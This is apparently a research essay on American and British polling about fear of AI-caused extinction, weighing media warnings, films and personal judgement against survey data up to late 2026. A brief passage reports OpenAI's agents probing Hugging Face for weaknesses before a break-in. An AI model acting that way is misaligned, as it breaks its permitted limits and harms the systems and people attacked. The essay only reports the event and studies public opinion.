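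In June, days after the extinction statement, the median estimate in a Rethink Priorities poll was 15% by 2100. Much of this apparent fifteenfold increase in less than three months may come from how the pollsters collected answers. Public First offered six options. The third-lowest was 1%, and people who are unsure tend to choose options near the middle. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that about 1% was also the most common answer in its poll, but the median was higher because many other people gave much larger numbers.

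### Before Hawking and Musk

Polls from 2015 onward don't show what people thought before they had heard any famous warning. Monmouth began its first AI poll on 30 March 2015, less than four months after Stephen Hawking's BBC interview and about five months after Musk's speech. YouGov's British series began the following year. AI Impacts' list of 45 American surveys begins with Monmouth's 2015 poll, so nobody seems to have measured extinction concern before 2014.

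The closest measure is a question about harm in general. In 1987 the company Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm to society, and Monmouth repeated the question in both its polls.

| Effect on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |

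Pessimism about AI is therefore much older than the warnings, and it barely changed in 36 years. Optimism fell by half, but the former optimists seem to have moved to a middle position. This gives some support to the science-fiction view, since *The Terminator* had come out three years before the 1987 poll and no technology executive was warning the public about AI. But people who thought in 1987 that AI would do more harm than good may have been thinking of factory jobs, so their answers are a poor measure of concern about extinction.

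If warnings from Musk and Hawking had caused the 44% in Monmouth's first poll, people who followed news about AI should have been more worried than those who didn't. But 44% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Worry varied much more with education, but in the opposite direction from what this explanation would predict. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people with no education beyond high school, although graduates were more than twice as likely to have heard a lot about AI.

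This makes it unlikely that news coverage was the main source of the worry in 2015. It isn't proof, because Monmouth asked about "recent developments", not warnings, and a person could have seen a headline about Hawking and robots without counting it as one. Educated people may also have met more counterarguments, as we would expect from John Zaller's model of opinion.

In January 2023, worry was again similar among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard little or nothing. The share who had heard a lot had almost tripled by then, from 12% to 35%. But worry seems to have risen by a similar amount in both groups, so the growth in awareness probably does not explain the 11-point rise.

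### ChatGPT and the warnings came together

Monmouth has no figures between its 2015 and 2023 polls, so the 11-point rise could have happened at any time in those eight years. ChatGPT may have caused some of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before the second poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of it or similar products.

YouGov's pick-list has the opposite weakness. Its figure was still 7% in February 2022, so almost all of the rise came in the following 15 months. ChatGPT, the open letter and the extinction statement all came out in that period, so the timing can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the new products. YouGov mentioned both when it reported the result. Pew's 14-point rise in general unease between 2022 and 2023 has the same problem.

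We might hope to solve this by combining the series. Call the gradual change before ChatGPT *d*, the effect of ChatGPT *c*, and the effect of the 2023 warnings *w*, all in percentage points:

- Monmouth, 2015 to January 2023: *d* + *c* = 11
- YouGov's pick-list, 2016 to early 2022: *d* = 2
- YouGov's pick-list, early 2022 to 2023: *c* + *w* = 10

The solution is *c* = 9 and *w* = 1, which would mean that the warnings hardly mattered. However, this treats a point on a pick-list as equal to a point on a stand-alone question and assumes that American and British opinion changed in the same way. If we take *d* from YouGov's planning question instead, *d* is 16 and ChatGPT would have reduced concern by 5 points. The calculation is worthless because the answer depends entirely on which series we choose.

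Separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT would have required asking the public the same question in autumn 2022, February 2023 and summer 2023. Even then, part of any rise in concern might have come from the two together. A letter about the dangers of powerful AI would have attracted less attention if people hadn't just been talking to a chatbot, and people who used one for homework might not have thought of extinction until a famous scientist raised it.

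The effect of the extinction statement is a little easier to isolate, because Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry before and after it. In April 2023, 28% of Americans worried at least a fair amount about the negative effects of AI on their lives or on society. In early June, days after the statement, 32% did. The four-point rise is small for a warning that made headlines around the world, and other news in those seven weeks could have contributed to the rise. But people can take extinction more seriously without worrying about AI day to day, so the question could have missed some of the statement's effect.

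### The fall to 36% and the recovery

Concern fell after the spring of 2023. Nanji, in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, reported that 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults from late November and early December 2024. That was ten points lower than in April 2023, too large a drop to be sampling error. By April 2026 the figure had recovered to 45%, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026). That survey asked about extinction after a long series of questions about other harms, which may have raised the figure slightly, but changes in question order had made no difference in 2023.

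Comparing this series with YouGov's question about AI's overall effect on society helps explain what happened. The figures for that question begin in June 2023, two months after those for extinction.

| | 2023 | December 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect AI to have negative effects on society | 35% | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |

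Between 2023 and the end of 2024, concern about extinction fell by ten points, while general opinion of AI hardly changed. Pew's measure of unease also stayed almost level, at 52% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

The elite-messaging view predicts this fall in concern. The warnings dominated the news in the spring of 2023, but in the autumn of 2024 Sam Altman wrote an essay about the future of AI without mentioning extinction. Concern that depended on headlines would have faded with them. People's own judgement of AI explains the fall less well, because the systems became more capable over those months. If people had found chatbots less frightening once the novelty wore off, their opinion of AI's effect on society should have improved too.

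The size of the fall also limits how much the headlines can explain, because concern at its lowest point was still 78% of its 2023 level (36 ÷ 46). Lasting effects of the warnings, films, people's own reasoning or a general readiness to worry could all have sustained it. If we set aside 25 points for a general readiness to worry, as before, concern specific to AI fell by almost half, from 21 points to 11. Two YouGov results suggest that this readiness matters: the 25% for aliens, and the 41% in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* who were concerned about an unnamed technology ending the human race.

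The recovery looks different from the fall because this time opinion of AI worsened in general. The share who expected negative effects on society rose by six points between December 2024 and March 2025, while extinction concern rose by just one. Most of the increase in extinction concern came between March and June. The margins of error are about four points, so this order is uncertain, but it is consistent with people turning against AI for other reasons and then becoming more willing to believe it could cause extinction.

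Young adults turned against AI most sharply. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), unease among people over 30 rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, but among younger adults it has kept rising. Old films don't explain this change, since there is no reason they would have started to frighten young people in 2025.

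Fear for one's own job doesn't fit the timing well either. In YouGov polls from July 2023, March 2024, August 2024, June 2025 and April 2026, between 34% and 36% of American workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. The share may have dipped between those polls, because Nanji reported that 72% of respondents in the late 2024 survey were not concerned about this, leaving at most 28% who were, but those respondents may have included people without jobs. YouGov (2025) also found that the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while extinction concern was rising.

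Fear for other people's jobs is a more plausible explanation for the recovery in extinction concern. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. But that fear may come partly from elite messaging. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) points out that it matches industry warnings, such as Dario Amodei's prediction of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market. Executives could therefore have contributed to the recovery even when they were talking about employment.

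## How many people know of the warnings

Warnings about AI extinction can cause concern only in people they have reached, directly or through others. This allows a test of the messaging view that doesn't depend on dates. Subtracting the share of people reached from the share concerned gives the minimum share whose concern has another source. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. If the warnings had reached only 20% of Americans, at least 26 percentage points of that concern would need another explanation. If they had reached 60%, the test couldn't rule out that they caused all of the concern, but it wouldn't show that they caused any of it.

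Nobody seems to have measured *R*, since no published poll appears to have asked people whether they had heard of the open letter of March 2023, the extinction statement of May 2023 or experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Pollsters told people about the warnings instead. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 American adults within days of the open letter. It told them, in a question beginning "As you may know", that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a pause, but it didn't ask whether they already knew.

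YouGov also described the letter to its respondents, though in its second poll it left the description out for a randomly chosen group. In that group 57% supported a pause in AI development, compared with 61% of those who read about the letter first. The gap could be small because most people already knew of the letter, or because the letter didn't impress them, so it reveals little about awareness. (With only a few hundred people in each group, it could also be chance.)

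### Hearing of AI and hearing the warnings

People can hear a lot about AI without learning that experts warn of extinction, and can know of the warnings without knowing how likely the experts think extinction is. Pollsters have good figures only for how much people have heard about AI in general. Northeastern University (2023) asked 1,001 American adults how much they had heard or read about AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar question asked of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026.

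Morning Consult asked about two subjects closer to the warnings. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a machine's ability to do any task a human can. The other was the "AI singularity", the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence.

| What people had heard about | Pollster | A lot or more | Less than a lot | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2023 | Northeastern University | 38% | 59% | 3% |
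| AGI, April 2023 | Morning Consult | 18% | 63% | 18% |
| The singularity, April 2023 | Morning Consult | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| AI, early 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 45% | 52% | 4% |

Nearly everyone had heard of AI in 2023, but a third of Americans had heard nothing about machines overtaking human intelligence, at least by the name "singularity". These figures are a poor substitute for *R*, because a person could read that Musk wanted a pause without ever seeing that word, and some people claim to know terms they have never seen.

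People who use AI more often have heard more about AGI and worry more about extinction. In Morning Consult's poll, 50% of people who used AI every week had heard a lot about AGI, compared with 7% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. In YouGov's poll from the same month, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This pattern is consistent with the messaging view, but frequent users could also have learned to worry from the tools. The 37% is hard to explain by close attention to the debate, since few non-users had heard a lot about AGI and the rest had at most limited exposure to the warnings.

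Many people haven't heard of the companies that issue the warnings either. In a survey of registered voters by Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, at least 92% had heard of each of the largest technology firms, such as Google and Amazon, and 74% had heard of OpenAI, but only 47% had heard of Anthropic. Few companies are accused of marketing through fear as often as Anthropic. However, a television viewer can remember what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI and forget which company he runs.

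### What the surprise of September 2026 suggests

Far fewer people probably knew of experts' estimates of the risk than knew that some experts were worried. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported an online panic among "millions" who had just discovered that leading researchers calculate the odds of human extinction. The estimates were old. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance at 10% to 20%, Musk had put it as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

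If most people didn't know these figures before September, the figures can't explain most of the concern that pollsters had already found, such as the 45% in YouGov's April 2026 poll. Most people probably didn't know them, but Axios' "millions" is a journalist's impression, not a measurement. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so ten million surprised Americans would be fewer than 4% of them. Coxon's post had over 110 million views, but one person can view a post several times, many X users live outside the United States, and some viewers already knew about the debate.

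The best awareness figure is for a different news story. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Someone could follow that story without learning that anybody feared extinction. People may also exaggerate how closely they follow the news when a pollster describes a story to them.

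Even so, about three in ten didn't claim to have followed a heavily covered news story. The 2023 letters caused no comparable panic, so fewer people had probably heard of them, but any estimate of how many fewer would be a guess. If half the public had heard of them, the warnings could in principle account for all of the 46% in April 2023. The reach test would rule that out only if awareness was well below half.

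### Agreement without attention

Most Americans agreed with the extinction statement whether or not they had heard of it. In early June 2023, days after its release, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) gave 2,000 adults the same sentence without mentioning who had signed it, and 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% weren't sure. Most people therefore didn't need famous signatories to agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside nuclear war. Yet only about a third of people in Elsey and Moss's poll worried much about AI day to day.

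People are also less likely to name AI unprompted than to choose it from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

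When YouGov showed Britons a list in 2023, 17% chose AI, almost twice as many as named it without a list. That gap is odd because climate change went the other way, from 38% with a list to 58% without one. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly everyone filled all three blanks, while people choosing from YouGov's list picked about two items on average, so most causes should do better without a list. It guesses that AI did worse either because people don't think of it as a cause of extinction until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible, or because they do think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

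Belief in the danger also has surprisingly little to do with whether people rank AI as a top political issue. In the 2026 poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only about 2% of all voters thought so and also put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27). In total, 6% of voters put AI in their top two, so the other 4%, about two-thirds of them, came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely. That is about 5% of that group (4 ÷ 73). Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue, and because the figures are rounded, there may be no difference.

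This combination of high agreement and low salience fits poorly with agenda-setting theory, which predicts that warnings would make AI seem important before they changed beliefs. John Zaller's model fits better, because people could base their answers to a pollster on a half-remembered headline that otherwise has no effect on them. In that case, the warnings would have changed survey answers much more than beliefs.

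On the science-fiction view, people should recognise the idea easily but seldom raise it, which is roughly what happens. But films have also shown asteroids destroying the Earth, and in Rethink Priorities' survey 25% named asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events, nearly three times as many as named AI. Familiarity from films evidently isn't enough to make people think of a danger. Children also learn at school that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, whereas AI has never caused an extinction.

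The low priority people give AI counts most against the view that they reach the belief through their own careful judgement. Someone who has worked out that AI will probably kill everyone should care about it a great deal. Jain answers that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already had the most exposure to AI. He compares this to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The poll, as Jain reports it, also gave no deadline, so a voter who expects extinction in eighty years could sensibly want politicians to deal with rent first. These are good reasons for ranking AI second or third, but they explain less convincingly why people who expect extinction prioritise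 AI hardly more often than everyone else.

### Warnings that arrive second-hand

A warning can influence people who don't know it exists. They may pick up the idea from a half-read headline, a friend's remark or a joke about robots taking over, and later forget where it came from. Someone who has never heard of the extinction statement could therefore still be worried because of it.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues described part of this process in *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election. Many voters learned more about the campaign from other people than from newspapers or radio. The book proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to a minority of attentive people, and from them to their friends and families.

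A small attentive minority can spread a warning to most of the public by telling friends. Suppose that 20% of people hear a warning directly, and that everyone has five friends who would pass it on if they had heard it. The chance that none of the five heard it directly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About 26% of people (0.8 × 0.33) would then miss the warning, and the other 74% would hear it. The real share who hear it would be lower, because people who follow technology news tend to have friends who follow it too, and many people would never mention the warning.

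Forgetting the source can change how persuasive a message is. In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on disputed subjects, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. They told some students that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the students believed the trusted sources more. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the distrusted sources had risen. The students apparently remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources. Psychologists call this delayed rise the "sleeper effect", and later researchers could reproduce it only under certain conditions.

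If the sleeper effect applies to AI, it would help explain how executives could still frighten Americans, three-quarters of whom distrust them. Someone might dismiss Sam Altman's warning as salesmanship, later forget that it came from him, and keep a vague sense that AI could kill everyone.

Some evidence suggests that any influence the companies have is indirect. In Bryson Gillette's survey, Americans' main sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. Respondents who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions were more likely than others to seek no information about AI. Those who wanted companies to go ahead were more likely to get information from the companies. We would expect the opposite if the companies' messages frightened the people who received them, although enthusiasts are also the most likely to follow an AI company.

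Low awareness of a particular letter is weak evidence that the letter had little effect, since it may have influenced people second-hand. But that possibility isn't evidence that it did. If we assume that every worried person who can't name a warning has forgotten one, no awareness figure could ever be evidence against the messaging view. We could use the same reasoning to attribute the concern to films, since people can also forget watching *The Terminator*.

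### Evidence that could settle it

A pollster could start to measure awareness better by asking whether people had heard that some AI scientists fear extinction, without naming a document, and then asking about an invented letter. If 40% said they recognised the real warning and 15% said they recognised the invented one, the share who had really heard of the warning would be closer to 25%.

Interviewing the same people before and after a major warning would better test whether warnings spread second-hand. If they do, concern should rise even among people who say they never heard the warning, but later than among those who did, and mostly among those whose friends follow the news. If concern rises only among people who heard the warning themselves, forgotten conversations can't be adding much to it. Monmouth's polls are weak evidence of second-hand spread, because worry rose about equally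 between 2015 and 2023 among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who hadn't. But eight years is too long a gap to show any delay, and Monmouth interviewed different people each time.

Researchers could also look for clues to the source of people's fear in how they describe it. Someone who got the fear from campaigners, even third-hand, might describe a system that improves itself until nobody can control it. A film fan might describe robot soldiers, and a nurse who distrusts her hospital's software might talk about managers who rely on it too much. The categories would overlap, since reporters and campaigners borrow from films. Rethink Priorities put "robots" and "AI" in one category when it sorted its British answers, so its 9% figure doesn't distinguish between them, but re-sorting those answers would take little work.

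## Whether hearing the warnings raises concern

When researchers randomly choose who sees a warning, they can measure the exposure effect, which is how much seeing the warning changes a person's concern.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest test of this kind. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and whether it makes extinction seem more plausible. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The three experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

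One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes.

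The headlines about survival raised the rating for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. (The second used different questions.) Both effects remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but that increase was not significant after the correction.

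Polls report shares of people rather than average ratings, but we can convert one into the other. A five-point scale has four dividing lines, the first between 1 and 2 and the last between 4 and 5. The average rises by exactly the sum of the increases in the share of people above each line:

change in average = change in share above line 1 + line 2 + line 3 + line 4

A rise of 0.25 is therefore 25 percentage points spread over four lines. If a pollster had counted everyone above one of those lines as concerned, the five headlines would have raised the concerned share by about 6 points on average, though the rise could be larger at some lines than others.

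The effect is real but modest, and part of it may be general alarm about AI. In the first experiment, the headlines about survival also raised ratings for present harms such as bias by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for catastrophe. The question is also an awkward measure of concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that it mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years, but the article's text reports the effects on those answers only for present harms.

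The experiments could overstate the effect of warnings outside a laboratory, because participants were paid to read headlines that most people scroll past. They could also understate it, because a rewritten headline on a survey page is less frightening than a scientist on television saying that everyone might die.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on the subject, has tested articles and videos about AI extinction on American and Dutch audiences. Such tests are hard to interpret unless the final question comes after a delay, because someone who has just read an article about AI will easily name AI when asked what could end humanity, even if the article has not changed their mind.

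### An hour with a campaigner

People who hear the whole argument may change their minds more than people who read headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

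Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. Most (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

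The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, so the talk may not have caused the whole rise. People who had just listened to Soares might have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and people who left early may have been the least impressed. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems.

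The audience was also very unusual, with a median estimate before the talk of about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are probably easier to persuade than the public, but their estimates also had less room to rise because they were already high.

Before the talk, audience members who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard little. If each exposure to the arguments permanently raised a person's estimate, the first group's estimates should have been higher. Perhaps the effects of earlier exposures had faded, or perhaps newcomers attend such a talk only if they are already worried, which would hide a difference that exists in the wider population.

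If the pattern in the table holds more widely, warnings raise concern most among people hearing the argument for the first time, and less with each repetition.

### Executives or events

No published randomised trial seems to have varied who gives a warning about extinction. The closest substitute is a set of focus groups from the summer of 2026, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious tests political messages by having people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. It ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

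In the first round in late July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

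This suggests that people find an account of something AI has done more persuasive than a statement from someone who sells it, as we might expect given how few Americans trust the companies' leaders. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious gives no figures, didn't assign people to scripts at random, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second-round script directly acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, and participants in that round brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script may have prompted them, but their answers fit the idea that old stories make a new report easier to believe.

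The result also makes it hard to separate the effect of messaging from people's own judgement. The participants were reacting to a real event, but they learned of it from a script by a firm that was looking for the most persuasive case for regulation.

### Whether the effect lasts

Polls measure what people think on an ordinary day, so a warning affects the results only if its effect lasts for weeks or months. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up survey, and Kestin and Soares questioned their audience the same evening. Research on other political messages suggests the effect could fade. In 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when and how heavily television advertisements for a candidate for governor ran in different areas. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon faded.

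Polls from 2023 are consistent with the effect of the warnings fading. In April, after the open letter but before the extinction statement, YouGov found that 19% of Americans were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, almost six months after the statement, the figures were 18% and 25%. Total concern had gone from 46% to 43%. A three-point fall is close to what chance could produce, but there was clearly no sizable lasting rise.

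The statement could still have raised concern in June, but if so, the effect was gone by November. It may also have offset something else that was lowering concern, such as growing familiarity with chatbots. Neither possibility strongly supports the idea that a famous warning permanently changes how many people are worried.

### September 2026

In September 2026 the public heard far more warnings. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him.

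Coxon's post mostly repeated earlier warnings but reached far more people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier posts. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over similar complaints about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Because the message was similar and the reach at least sixteen times greater, September works as a rough natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers determined who saw the warning.

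The polls that followed produced alarming headlines. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

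None of these figures shows that concern rose, because none comes with an earlier answer to the same question. Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the 45% that YouGov (2026) found in April, nor Politico's 63% with the 27% of voters who told Jain's pollsters around the start of June that extinction was likely, because the questions differ too much.

Two pollsters did repeat a question, though neither asked about extinction:

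| Question | Pollster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Quinnipiac | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |

The Straits Times reports that the Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the true change between the two could be anywhere from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Quinnipiac's figure didn't rise, but its earlier poll came six months before, so concern could have dipped over the summer and recovered.

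Someone can come to fear extinction without changing their view of how AI affects society now, so these questions could have missed much of the warnings' effect. But if the warnings had newly convinced tens of millions of Americans that AI might kill them, more people would surely have called it harmful. Many respondents hadn't already taken a side. In September, half of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll either weren't sure whether AI's impact was good or bad or didn't answer.

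David Shor's figures suggest that the month may have changed how much people care about AI's dangers more than whether they believe in them. Someone who already thought AI dangerous could start to care about it without answering a question about danger any differently. A later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). On their own, those figures don't show whether opinion had changed. The best test would be for YouGov to repeat its stand-alone question with a full national sample in the months after September and compare the result with April's 45%.

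### What else was in the news

Even a clear rise in September would have had several possible causes. The Hugging Face break-in was still in the news. The Express Tribune's report on the Politico poll linked to another story from the same day, about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Coxon's claims probably seemed more believable to people who had read such stories, so the warnings and the incidents may together have had an effect that neither would have had alone.

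Americans were also already angry about AI for other reasons. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg points to data centres, the buildings of computers that run AI. Several pollsters found that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices.

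President Trump probably reduced concern by dismissing the warnings about extinction and arguing that slowing down would help China. If some of his supporters believed him, his reassurance offset part of the warnings' effect, and the warnings alone raised concern more than the poll totals show.

Lichtenberg's comparison also raises the possibility that existing public concern helped the warnings spread. Sharma's warning in February reached about a million views and Coxon's in September reached a hundred million, perhaps because the public had become more receptive in the meantime. Lichtenberg also considers another explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. A cascade can start for a trivial reason,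 such as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can spread true claims as easily as false ones.

### What party leaders say

Most people don't have time to study AI policy. According to elite-cue theory, they often adopt the positions of politicians they trust, and those who follow politics most closely do this most reliably. Trump dismisses the danger and Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence, so the theory predicts a wide gap between the parties. In September, the gap was fairly small on whether AI is dangerous and wider on what to do about it.

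| Question | Pollster | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2026 | 56% (Democrats) | 49% (Republicans) | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
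| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 75% (Democrats) | About 50% (Republicans) | About 25 |

The groups differ from row to row, and comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates, which tends to widen the gap. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of both Harris and Trump voters gave the most extreme answer in the Politico poll, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the difference between them came from the next answer, a significant risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. CBS News also found in mid-September that opinions didn't closely follow party, and Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, found that political alignment had no statistically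 significant effect on overall concern about AI.

A defender of elite-cue theory can reply that the cues were mixed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a forum on the dangers of AI with Sanders on 15 September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A conservative who looked to Republican politicians for guidance could have found support for either view, so the theory would predict a small gap.

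The theory is better at explaining how the gap developed. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026, the share had fallen to 49% among Republicans and risen to 56% among Democrats. Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party. Concern became equal in the two parties between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to office and made AI development a priority.

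Warnings from the industry don't explain this pattern well, because people in both parties heard them and only one party became more worried. Cues from political leaders, which are also elite messaging, explain it better. But they seem to have changed which people were worried rather than how many, since 52% of all Americans were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026.

In YouGov's polls, however, concern about extinction itself rose sharply among liberals after 2023. It hardly changed among conservatives, despite three years of warnings and Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

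Coxon's resignation can't have started the split, because Pew's figures are from June. An earlier YouGov survey also found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Liberals may have turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, and people who already dislike a technology may be quicker to believe the worst about it.

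### How much could the warnings explain?

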